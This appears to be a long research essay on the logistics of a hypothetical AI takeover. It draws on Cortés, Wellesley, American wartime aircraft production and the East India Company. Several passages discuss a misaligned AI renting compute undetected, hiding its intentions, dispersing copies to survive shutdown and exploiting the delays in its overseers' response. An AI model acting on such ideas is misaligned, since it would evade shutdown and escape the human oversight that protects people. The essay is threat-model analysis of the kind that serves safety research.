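The convoy left in February 1521. At least 8,000 porters carried the ships, another 2,000 carried food, and 20,000 warriors guarded them. 215 Spaniards went along, less than 1% of the total. The column stretched for more than six miles and took four days to reach Tetzcoco, the allied city by the lake.

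These numbers do not quite fit the formula. At 3 lb each, 30,000 people eat 90,000 lb a day, and 2,000 porters with 80 lb each could carry less than two days' worth. Either the warriors brought some of their own food, or people went hungry, or, quite possibly, the numbers are wrong. An important source is a set of testimonies from 1565, when Tlaxcala was documenting its services to the Spanish crown and chose the witnesses itself. Most of the witnesses were over 65, and one remembered only about 20,000 people.

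Tetzcoco's shipyard was well back from the shore, so the ships also needed a canal. Cortés wrote to the king that more than 8,000 local people worked on it each day for 50 days (translated in *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, Fitch 2004). The canal was about 12 feet wide and 12 feet deep, and Fabian gives its length as 9,100 feet. Some early chroniclers put the workforce at 400,000, while modern historians prefer 40,000. The larger figure may have come from counting days of labour, since 8,000 people working for 50 days makes 400,000.

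Feeding 8,000 diggers for 50 days would take 1.2 million lb of grain, or 15,000 porters' loads. No convoy from Tlaxcala could have supplied that much for long, but the city of Tetzcoco had its own farmland and cooks. The Aztecs tried at least three times to sabotage the shipyard and failed. On 28 April 1521, about eight months after López began, the ships entered the water. They helped cut Tenochtitlan off from food and fresh water. According to Mira Caballos, the fleet used a third of the Spaniards and most of their artillery, and about 2,000 canoes from Tetzcoco sailed with it.

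Fabian argues that the local people supplied the engineering as well as the labour. Ixtlilxochitl, the ruler of Tetzcoco, was in charge of building the canal, but the surviving accounts give little detail about how he did it. Fabian infers that Ixtlilxochitl and his advisers also planned the canal and chose its route, because the people of Tetzcoco had long experience of such work and no Spaniard mentioned helping with it in his testimony.

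The brigantines suggest that a technical lead may not be enough to decide a takeover. Cortés had a shipwright who could build a kind of warship that the Aztecs lacked, but he still needed eight months, timber from friendly territory, the support of a friendly city and tens of thousands of workers to launch thirteen of them on the lake.

### Wellesley's bullocks

In 1803 Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, had to supply an army across the Deccan plateau in India. He was fighting for the East India Company, a British trading company with its own armies, against two rulers of the Maratha Confederacy. Famine and earlier wars had left little food in the country, so he could not count on foraging. He wrote that the country was "completely exhausted", with empty villages and uncultivated fields.

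*Wellesley in India* (Provin, 2021) puts Wellesley's force at just over 9,000 of his own men and 5,400 allied cavalry. Armies in India typically had twice as many followers as soldiers. If his did, he had about 43,000 people to feed, and they would have eaten about 130,000 lb of grain a day.

Wellesley began by capturing the fortress of Ahmednagar on 12 August, which gave him a depot near the enemy. Grain merchants under contract then followed the army with huge herds of bullocks. Where there is grazing, bullocks can live on grass instead of eating their loads, so the limit in the formula becomes much looser. But the animals need time and a safe place to graze. Maratha horsemen made it dangerous to let the herds wander far from camp or to send out foragers without a strong guard, and Wellesley fortified his camp every night.

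Wellesley also attacked his opponents' supplies. The Maratha cavalry lived largely by plunder, and the rivers were high after the rains. He reckoned he could bridge the rivers faster than the Marathas could, so he used them to pen the horsemen in and keep them from new places to raid. The monsoon had ruined an earlier British march on Seringapatam, the capital of Mysore. In a despatch printed in The Gazette, the commander of that march reported that the rains had come nearly a month early, many of his draught cattle had died, and most of the rest were very weak.

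In September Wellesley won at Assaye, where a third of his force was killed or wounded, and in November he won again at Argaum. The campaign in the Deccan ended when his troops stormed the fortress of Gawilghur on 15 December, four months after Ahmednagar fell.

*Beyond Beasts and Bullion* (Cooper, 1999) argues that the East India Company's logistical policy was essentially South Asian in origin, and disputes the claim by British writers that Wellesley created the British Indian army's supply system. The history of the army's bullocks supports Cooper's argument. According to *Amrit Mahal Transport of Hyder Ali and Tipu Sultan* (Notes on Indian History, 2020), the rulers of Mysore kept a breed of bullock for their armies that once helped Tipu Sultan cover about 400 miles in under four weeks. The British took over the herds when they defeated him in 1799, and the animals later made Wellesley's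 fast marches possible.

Randolf Cooper's later book, *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, places the war in a South Asian military economy where both sides competed for the same soldiers and services, and rejects the idea that better weapons, drill or doctrine explain the British victory. The Company's vast financial network let it hire what it needed. The merchants who fed Wellesley's army did not have to care who ruled the Deccan, as long as they believed that he would pay and that his troops could protect their herds.

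An AI with money could use suppliers in the same way. It could rent a data centre instead of owning one, and the owner would not need to share its aims. The owner may not even know what its customer is running, whereas a merchant in 1803 knew whose army he was feeding. This makes the AI's position easier for as long as its activity goes undiscovered.

### What AI systems consume

An AI model is a set of files. If those files fill one terabyte, a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second can deliver a copy in about 13 minutes over almost any distance. Moving the copy takes no food or porters, so the carriage formula does not apply to the AI itself.

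Supply limits still apply to any physical force the AI directs. Drones and robots use fuel or batteries, wear out, and run out of ammunition, and the trucks that supply them also burn fuel. The AI's copy needs a suitable, powered computer already in place at its destination, much as an army that carries no food must be fed on arrival.

The largest of these computers fill whole groups of buildings. The International Energy Agency wrote in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and it expected the largest then under construction to use 20 times as much. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI projected that several American sites would each reach a gigawatt of demand during 2026. A gigawatt is roughly what 800,000 American homes use.

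Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a site needs cooling for as long as it runs. It also needs network links, spare parts, people to look after it, and new chips if it is to grow. Losing some of these would affect the site much sooner than losing others.

| Need | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|
| Electricity | The machines stop, at once or when the backup runs out |
| Cooling | Chips slow down or switch off, often within minutes |
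| Network links | Copies keep running but cannot reach anything outside |
| Spare parts | Capacity shrinks as broken machines pile up |
| New chips | Existing machines keep working, but the site cannot grow |
| Maintenance staff | Small faults accumulate until one stops something important |

A data centre that relied on backup diesel generators for long would need fuel convoys, as armies have. A large generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so a one-gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would burn about 6 million litres a day, enough to fill some 200 road tankers. Some sites have their own gas-fired power stations, but these depend on a pipeline.

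Hardware fails often at this scale. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times over a 54-day period, about once every three hours. It traced roughly 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Kokolis and colleagues at Meta projected in a 2025 paper on the company's research clusters that a job using about 131,000 chips would fail roughly every 14 minutes.

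These rates make AI hardware look more fragile than it is. When thousands of chips train one model together, a single fault can halt them all, but software can usually restart the job from a saved point. When copies of a model run separately on different machines, a fault in one doesn't stop the others. About 220 of Meta's interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory. Even if each fault had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year. At that rate, it would still have more than 60% of them after five years without replacements, provided that power, cooling and other equipment kept working. A takeover that lasted months could probably manage without new chips, but it would still need electricity.

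A data centre's on-site workforce is small. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that it would have about 100 full-time staff when finished. Wellesley's army, by comparison, may have had nearly 30,000 followers. An AI would have far fewer people to persuade, pay or replace with robots, though each of them would be well placed to shut equipment down. The 100 also excludes everyone who runs the power stations, maintains the grid and makes the parts.

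### Fixed sites and dispersed computing

A marching army is hard to starve because it can move towards food, but a gigawatt data centre cannot move, and its buildings, power lines and cooling plant are easy to see from the air. An opponent may be able to stop it by cutting the power, without having to out-argue the AI or break into its software. Even an accident can do serious damage. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 government systems offline.

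Cutting off a site can also harm the side that does it. The army besieging Tenochtitlan did not need the city's services, but a modern government that shut down a large data centre might also shut down hospitals, banks and parts of its own administration. It would have to be fairly sure that the AI was dangerous before it accepted that damage. If the AI has hidden its intentions, officials may hesitate for a long time. And if the AI's human allies control the government, the people with the authority to cut the power are on its side.

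A common reply is that an AI could spread copies of itself across many smaller sites, on computers it had stolen or rented under false names. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by the AI evaluation group METR in 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to AI agents spreading on a large scale, if the agents were capable enough to earn money, obtain computers and avoid being shut down.

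Dispersal helps an AI survive much more than it helps it act. Suppose copies are running at 100 sites of equal size, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and closing each one. If the sites are independent, the defenders have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding them all, and should expect to miss about ten. The AI almost certainly survives, but with about a tenth of its computing power, and it then has to rebuild while people are looking for it.

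Several small sites also have trouble doing the work of one large site. Training a powerful new model usually involves moving huge amounts of data between chips, which is much slower over the public internet than inside one building. Separate copies of an AI that write software, send messages or plan operations need to exchange far less data, so dispersal would slow them less. If capable models come to run on cheaper and more common hardware, an AI would have many more places to hide. Each would still need power and an owner who did not notice the extra computing or did not mind it.

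## Production: how fast physical power can grow

An AI with electricity and computers can plan and persuade, but it needs people or machines to occupy a building. If it cannot get existing weapons, somebody has to make new ones. How long that takes depends on how quickly a design can become a working factory, and then on how quickly factories can multiply.

### Fodor's argument and its peacetime examples

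Fodor, the critic who doubted that an AI could inspire loyalty, also thought that takeover stories moved too quickly from invention to mass production. He pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and that the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Making something new requires precision factories, specific raw materials, rounds of testing, and know-how that people gain only by doing the work. Fodor concluded that even a very capable AI would need years to build a nanofactory, a hypothetical plant that makes products molecule by molecule, and that secrecy would make the job harder.

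Kokotajlo replied that intelligence can replace some trial and error. He noted that speedrunners finish video games far sooner than good players do, even without exploiting bugs, and that engineers build familiar things faster than new ones. He argued that an AI could also choose among several powerful technologies, and would need only one that it could develop with few experiments. He expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take anywhere from a day to five years. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so neither man could point to direct evidence.

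A simpler weakness of Fodor's two real examples is that they come from peacetime. The American government did not expect to lose a war if the F-35 or the carrier came late. A fairer test is what an industrial country has done when it feared losing a war.

### The conversion of American industry after 1940

In 1940 American companies still built aircraft largely by hand. They made about 13,000 that year, fewer than half of them for the armed forces. In 1944 they made more than 96,000 military aircraft, nearly 16 times the 1940 military total, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces. Measured by weight, output rose 45-fold, because the aircraft had also become much larger.

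*The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the history that contains that chapter, records that the government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting the factories. The new capacity was almost complete within a year of the country entering the war, but output did not peak until 1944. Manufacturers spent much of the time in between learning to use the factories. The average worker produced 49 pounds of airframe a month in March 1943 and 96 pounds in May 1944.

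The Ford Motor Company's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the best-known case. Early in 1941, Ford agreed to mass-produce the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Quigley, writing for the Warfare History Network, says construction had begun by April. Ford was supposed to deliver the first bomber in May 1942, but the plane did not fly until September. Sherman, in a local newspaper, counts 56 bombers in 1942, then 31 in January 1943 alone and 190 that June. In April 1944 the workers finished 453 in 468 working hours, or one about every 63 minutes, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the site by The Henry Ford museum.

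According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, Bill Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to organize war production, expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run roughly matched his forecast, taking about 17 months to produce its first bomber and 19 more to reach its best month.

Paperwork caused much of the delay. Consolidated had sketches and templates but no blueprints that Ford could use, so 200 Ford engineers worked in shifts around the clock to redraw the aircraft. By the time they got their 30,000 drawings from San Diego to Detroit, 10,000 were out of date. Consolidated kept changing the design, which made finished tools useless, and Quigley puts the resulting delay at six months. Ford also struggled to keep its staff, since the plant was far from Detroit and wartime rationing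 limited petrol and tyres. In one month it hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100.

Accounts disagree about who was to blame. Quigley reports that Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated waste in war production, cleared Ford and blamed Consolidated's meddling. But The Henry Ford describes Truman as unimpressed by Ford's explanations, and *The Production Record* notes that Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. Ford's experience with cars eventually helped. By Quigley's figures, the centre section of a wing took six and a half hours of labour at Willow Run, against about 1,500 at Consolidated.

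In September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month, but the government cut its order sharply because the war was shifting towards Japan and the army wanted the more advanced B-29. Anyone who takes three years to build an arsenal runs the same risk that opponents or circumstances will change before it is ready.

Across the industry, solving one shortage tended to expose another. Companies lacked machine tools until the end of 1942, then aluminium until the summer of 1943, and then skilled workers. They were short of experienced managers for much of the war. Finished aircraft were not always usable. In the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was stripping about a fifth of its new aircraft for spare parts. The government later set up 28 centres, not all open at once, to modify aircraft that had already left the factory.

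Even in wartime, most new American aircraft models took two to three years to get from the start of design to the fifth finished machine. Designers had already started work on nearly all the mass-produced models by June 1940, a year and a half before Pearl Harbor. We can therefore use the wartime record to answer Fodor on how quickly a country can produce more of a weapon it has already designed, but it is much weaker evidence about a weapon nobody has yet invented.

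How fast production can grow also depends on who gives the orders. In 1940 many small firms preferred making civilian goods to taking aircraft work, until the government drastically cut civilian production after Pearl Harbor. A head of government who used AI to seize power might be able to do the same. A misaligned AI without legal authority would have to outbid other customers or persuade a government to act for it.

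### Doubling time

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. If it starts at S and doubles every T years, the time it needs to reach a target G is:

t = T × log₂(G / S)

Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). That is ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. Most of the robots are built near the end. After five doublings there are only 32 million, about 3% of the target, so an opponent who judges the danger by the number of robots may react late.

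American output of military aircraft rose about 16-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling about once a year. By weight, it doubled about every nine months. Monthly output at the Willow Run plant doubled about every two months in the first half of 1943, but the next doubling took about eight months. A single plant eventually reaches capacity, and further growth then depends on how fast people can build more plants.

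The aircraft industry also grew by taking workers and factories from the rest of the economy. Its workforce rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million at the end of 1943, drawn from the existing population. Growth of this kind has to slow when there are no more workers to recruit or factories to convert, unless the industry can make its own workers.

### The industrial explosion

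Robots that could build robots and factories would remove that limit. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expected industrial growth to speed up in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. In the third stage, very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

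The yearly figure is for a world where AI has taken over all cognitive work but physical technology is no better than today's. Davidson and Hadshar expected growth to speed up from there, because production usually gets cheaper and faster by a steady percentage each time a manufacturer's total past output doubles. If, for illustration, the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about four and a half years instead of ten. Under the same rule, infinitely many doublings would fit within five years, so the rule must stop holding at some point.

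A very intelligent AI might learn more from each robot it built. One of the two argued in a later discussion that this would give a single jump, after which the old pattern would resume. If the AI had ten times as much useful experience, the 20% rule would cut the doubling time by about half, once. Many people would expect a much larger gain from superintelligence, but this estimate assumes that the AI learns in the same way as a human manufacturer, only more efficiently.

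Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure with a different method. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. At present, people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building more factories would also be of little use now without people to staff them.

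With the production methods of 2017, the automated economy doubles in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If only half its output goes into growth, doubling takes 20 months. Without fossil fuels, it takes closer to two years. Binder also tested the case where humans still have to do one task in 20, and found that workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so output could grow 20-fold before they ran out.

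Growth would be slower at first because the world has few capable robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, adds that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit such an economy, since there is little point in building a factory to last fifty years if its owner will outgrow it in two.

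Binder's result is good evidence that materials and machinery in general would not limit growth to today's rates. It is weaker evidence about particular bottlenecks, because an industry's average can hide its dependence on a single irreplaceable supplier. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used in the most advanced chip plants. The calculation also assumes AI that can do any human job, including operating robots, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly a less capable system could build an army.

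Kokotajlo has suggested much faster growth as an upper bound. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he argued that grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, so nothing in physics prevents a robot economy from doing the same. These examples show that such growth is possible, but not how long it would take to design machines capable of it. Kokotajlo did not expect growth to start that fast. He thought a company with superintelligent AI would first buy or partner with car factories, convert them to make robots, and hire millions of people. An AI could watch unskilled workers through their phones and tell them where to put each part. He expected AI to learn to control robots very quickly, and thought making enough robots would be the bigger bottleneck.

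### Robots, chip plants and power connections

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
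| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

A scenario that begins with factories making a million humanoids a year leaves out six doublings from the 2025 figure. At the recent pace, those would take only three years, but Denain and Rivière do not trust that trend. It starts from very small numbers, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

Gearboxes are the tightest limit on making more humanoid robots. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them to convert a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong joint movement. Six of these are of one important type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type each year. That limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Suppliers can raise that limit, since gearboxes are much easier to make than chips.

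New factories take time too. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China with unlimited money. Most Western countries need two years or more, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These forecasts leave out robots that build robots and assume that people run the expansion, so they may be too low for a world with superhuman AI. They also assume unlimited money and a willing market, which an AI working in secret would not have.

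Drones matter more than humanoids for an early seizure of power, because factories already make millions of them and they can be dangerous without hands. Manufacturers supplying the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and grew to make more than 2 million first-person-view drones a year. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030, but most of these would be far too small to hold territory.

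Chip plants take longer to build than robot factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, more than three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months. An AI could start building robots with existing chips, but it would need new chip plants to keep doubling its number of robots for long.

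The wait for electricity can be longer still. The International Energy Agency reported in *Energy and AI* that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Builders with enough money can sometimes avoid these delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a large data centre running in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. This works for one site at a time, as long as empty factories and spare turbines are available.

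### Which delays can thinking shorten?

Some of these delays come from the time people need to think. Ford's engineers spent months redrawing a bomber, and capable AI could do most of that work in days. It could also plan deliveries, find subcontractors and coach new workers. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that American aircraft plants in the Second World War raised their productivity when orders surged, mainly where capacity was tightest. They improved their methods, contracted out work and reduced absenteeism. These are largely organizational changes, which suggests that better management can get much more output from the same factory.

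Greater intelligence does less to shorten other delays. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. A ship from China to northern Europe takes a month or more, and an advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture. Testing whether a part will survive two years of use may take a long time even if engineers speed up the wear. An AI can choose better experiments and run many at once, but it still has to wait when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

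A short calculation shows how much the mix matters. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project that lasts T years, and AI does the thinking *s* times faster, the new length is:

T × ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose thinking took up 80% of the F-35 project's fifteen years and AI did that thinking 100 times faster. The project would still take just over three years, nearly all of it spent on physical work. However fast the AI was, the project could take less than one year only if thinking had taken up more than 93% of the original time.

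The formula is too pessimistic about speed, because thinking can also replace a slow step with a quicker one. Cortés, for example, saved the ironwork from his old ships and reused it. An AI could use a steel frame instead of concrete, buy an existing factory, or choose a weapon that needs less testing. It is hard to know in advance how many slow steps have a substitute.

Permits are another source of delay. Tesla's know-how and the time concrete takes to set were the same in Shanghai as elsewhere, so permits, labour and nearby suppliers probably explain most of the gap between six months and two years. An AI could fill in a permit application in minutes and still wait a year for a decision, although a government that wanted the factory could decide the same day.

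Detailed records of recent factory projects would help settle which delays matter most, because they would show whether people spent each day of delay waiting for a drawing, a delivery, a test result or an official's approval. Comparing a plant with a second copy built by the same company would also help. If the copy is finished much sooner, design and learning took up a large part of the first schedule. If it takes nearly as long, physical work or getting permission probably took up a large part of the schedule.

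AI is now good enough at engineering to test Fodor's view more directly. If companies give it their design and planning work and new plants start producing in half the time, his examples will look badly out of date. If the designs are finished in days but the first products come out no sooner, he will have been right that the delay comes from other steps.

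## Distance and delay: how the East India Company came to rule Bengal

A year's wait for a permit would slow an AI that wanted to build a factory, but when officials are slow to stop something, the delay helps whoever is doing it. Between 1756 and 1765 the East India Company, a trading firm with a small office in London, took control of Bengal, the richest province in India. The directors and members of Parliament responsible for overseeing the Company usually didn't learn what its men had done until at least half a year later. Writers who ask whether an AI company could grow more powerful than a government now often use the Company as an example.

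### From trading posts to taxes

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Accounts differ on what else the charter allowed. The political scientist Allison Stanger writes in *The AI Raj* (2025) that it allowed only trading posts, negotiation and defence, while the historian William Dalrymple writes in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026) that it authorized colonies and war from the start. Later charters made the Company's powers explicit, and by 1677 it had the right to make war on non-Christian rulers and to mint coins. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was already governing people in its own settlements in the seventeenth century.

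For most of that time the Company was too weak to conquer a province, and it lost a war against the Mughal Empire in the 1680s. The empire began to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and provincial governors called nawabs became rulers in practice. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy 2010) describes a market for protection, in which rich but weak states paid one army to keep another away. European companies joined this market. According to Weapons and Warfare's *British Sepoys*, their local representatives hired out troops to Indian princes for cash and the promise of trade concessions.

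In June 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta after its officials strengthened their fort without his permission. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive north with a fleet, and he recaptured Calcutta on 2 January 1757. The council had suggested that he look for allies among the nawab's discontented subjects, but nobody in London had approved an attempt to replace the nawab.

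Clive's allies came from the top of Bengal society. The Jagat Seths were bankers who lent to rulers and merchants, and Siraj had threatened them. Mir Jafar was one of Siraj's senior generals. They agreed that Clive would march against Siraj and Mir Jafar would hold back his troops. After replacing Siraj as nawab, Mir Jafar would pay the Company and its officers enormous sums.

The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. *Anarchy in the East India Company*, Goedecke's notes on an earlier book by Dalrymple, describes a rainstorm that soaked the nawab's ammunition while Clive's men covered theirs with tarpaulins. But the bargain mattered more than the rain, because Mir Jafar's large force did not fight. Roy quotes an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Clive personally received £234,000.

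Mir Jafar could not keep up his payments, so officials in Calcutta replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim. According to Weapons and Warfare's *La Bataille de Wandiwash 1760*, Mir Kasim gave the Company the taxes of several more districts in return for troops to defend what remained of his state. He then challenged the Company's exemption from inland tolls, and in July 1763 the Company sent those troops to arrest him. When they failed, it declared war.

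Mir Kasim fled west and joined forces with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. At Buxar in October 1764, around 7,000 Company troops defeated their army of nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. Buxar is better evidence of the Company's military strength than Plassey, because this time the Company had no general on the other side waiting to take the throne. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where about 20 million people lived. Clive expected this to bring in about £1.65 million a year after expenses.

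### How Bengal paid for further conquest

The grant gave the Company a regular income that did not depend on trade. It used the money to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory, which brought in more taxes. In 1796–97 the Company's three Indian governments spent 81% of their revenue directly on the military, according to Roy.

Even so, taxes did not cover the cost of the Company's wars, and it borrowed the rest. It raised 90% of its war finance in India, although lenders in England charged about 5% interest, half the Indian rate. The Company could borrow because Bengal's taxes gave lenders reason to expect repayment. India therefore supplied most of the soldiers, taxes and credit for its own conquest, and the Company needed relatively little from home once it controlled a rich province.

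The Company's rivals also taxed, borrowed and fought, but their revenues shrank. The revenue of the Peshwa, who headed the Maratha Confederacy, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813. Roy attributes the difference partly to land. Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile in 1795, while the Peshwa's territory yielded about £33 in 1800.

The other part of Roy's explanation is how each side treated the landlords and commanders who collected taxes. Indian rulers who needed troops gave commanders the right to tax more land, so each war left the ruler with less tax revenue. The Company made landlords' rights easier to sell and threatened forced sales to make landlords pay their taxes. It could do this partly because it was an outsider with no old obligations to military families. Roy's figures for the Indian states are much rougher than those for the Company, which had to keep accounts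 for Parliament, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if the figures are considerably wrong.

The army grew with the revenue. Figures for 1763 and 1805 come from the Encyclopedia.com entry *Indian Army*, and the others from Roy.

| Year | Company troops | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | 3,000 | The force at Plassey |
| 1763 | 18,230 | The Bengal, Madras and Bombay armies |
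| 1805 | 154,500 | The same three armies |
| 1808 | 153,000 | The standing army |
| 1832 | 130,000 | The standing army |

Other counts are higher. Dalrymple gives about 200,000 men in 1803, and the National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. These counts may include troops that the table leaves out.

Between 1763 and 1805 the three armies grew about 8.5-fold, doubling roughly every 14 years. Revenue grew much more slowly, from about £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800. Borrowing covered part of the gap, and debt rose from 120% of yearly revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809.

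A simple condition shows when borrowing for conquest pays. Suppose a war costs C, lenders charge interest at a rate *i*, and the new territory yields taxes of R a year but costs G a year to govern and garrison. The conquest covers its interest only if:

R − G ≥ *i*C

A war costing £5 million, borrowed at 10%, would need a surplus of £500,000 a year to cover the interest. The lands the Company took from the Peshwa in 1818 yielded only about that much in total, before the cost of a garrison. Their revenue was about £10 per square mile, a fifth of Bengal's. Bengal was rich enough to fund conquests that could not easily have paid for themselves, which supports the commenter on Kokotajlo's talk who doubted that each conquest pays for the next.

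Wider conquest was slow as well as expensive. The Company fought Mysore on and off from 1767 to 1799, the Marathas from 1775 to 1818, and the Sikhs from 1845 to 1849. By the mid-1850s, almost a century after Plassey, it governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

### What London knew, and when

A letter from London to Bengal usually took about six months by sail, and a reply took at least as long. Ships had to wait for the right winds. Nick Robins says in Gresham College's *This Imperious Company* that a ship leaving London for the East might return two years later. Even the fastest journey took 100 days before the Suez Canal opened in 1869, according to Chapman's *New geography new economy*. Urgent letters could save time by going overland.

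| Event | When it happened | When London heard |
|---|---|---|
| The nawab captures Calcutta | June 1756 | About June 1757 |
| Clive wins at Plassey | June 1757 | February 1758 |
| The emperor grants the right to tax | August 1765 | April 1766 |

News that the Company had lost Calcutta therefore reached London at about the time Clive was overthrowing the man who had captured it. In November 1757, still unaware of Plassey, the directors ordered four senior officials, not including Clive, to take turns as governor of Bengal. When the order arrived in June 1758, the officials in Calcutta set it aside and asked Clive to govern. The directors, who had by then heard about Plassey, had already decided to appoint him themselves.

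The British government was no quicker. In January 1759 Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war with France, proposing that the Crown take over the Company's conquests. Clive's agent, John Walsh, discussed the idea with Pitt and wrote to Clive about it on 26 November. According to Chandra, Pitt found the proposal worth accepting but delicate, because the Company's charter had twenty years to run and the Crown might not be entitled to the land. Clive sailed for England in February 1760, before Walsh's letter could have reached him.

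The time that a person on the spot has before orders can stop them is:

W = *n* + *d* + *e*

Here *n* is the time news takes to reach the overseer, *d* is the time the overseer takes to decide, and *e* is the time the order takes to arrive and have an effect. News of Plassey took about eight months to reach London, and the directors' order of November 1757 took about seven months to reach Calcutta. If the directors had taken two months to decide, the total would have been 17 months. Clive went from recapturing Calcutta to winning at Plassey in less than six months, so he could have fought nearly three such campaigns before an order from London could stop the first.

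Delay also hurt the Company's men, who needed more than six months to recover Calcutta because help had to come from Madras. But it slowed them less than it slowed their overseers, the directors, who were always responding to old letters while the men in Bengal could act on what they saw.

### Why the men on the spot did what they did

Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives an agent the power to act for them, and the agent uses it in ways the principal would not have chosen. The problem is worse when the principal cannot see what the agent is doing and when the two want different things.

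Company officials had aims of their own. They could trade on their own account while working for the Company, and many went to India to get rich. Emily Erikson, in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014), argues that this private trade encouraged the Company's men to explore new markets and created an information network between its ports. The directors therefore had a commercial reason to tolerate loose control. In Bengal, loose control also let officials enrich themselves by changing the ruler. The directors often opposed war, and Roy notes that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream opinion in Britain condemned conquest as bad for a trading company.

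Goedecke lists the Company's independence among the reasons it beat the French, whose officials often had to ask Paris before acting. British control of the sea and the Company's sounder trading business also helped, so it is hard to tell how much independence mattered by itself.

Nicholas Anderson tests the role of communication more systematically in *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025), a study of territory that great powers gained without their leaders' prior approval. One of his cases is Sind, now part of Pakistan. In 1843 Charles Napier, a general serving the Company, invaded it without authorization, with about 3,000 men. The prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called this "unconscionable folly", but Britain kept the territory. William Gladstone, a member of the cabinet, later explained that keeping it would do less harm than giving it up.

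Anderson argues that leaders find such conquests hard to reverse once the money is spent, the public supports the soldiers and the country's reputation is at stake. They are more likely to refuse the territory if keeping it could bring a serious conflict with another power.

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson classified 251 territorial gains by great powers since 1816 and found that 55 of them, or 22%, were unauthorized. The share was 38% in territories without a telegraph station and 8% in those with one. After he accounted for the year, the distance from the capital and several other factors, the gap was still 23 percentage points.

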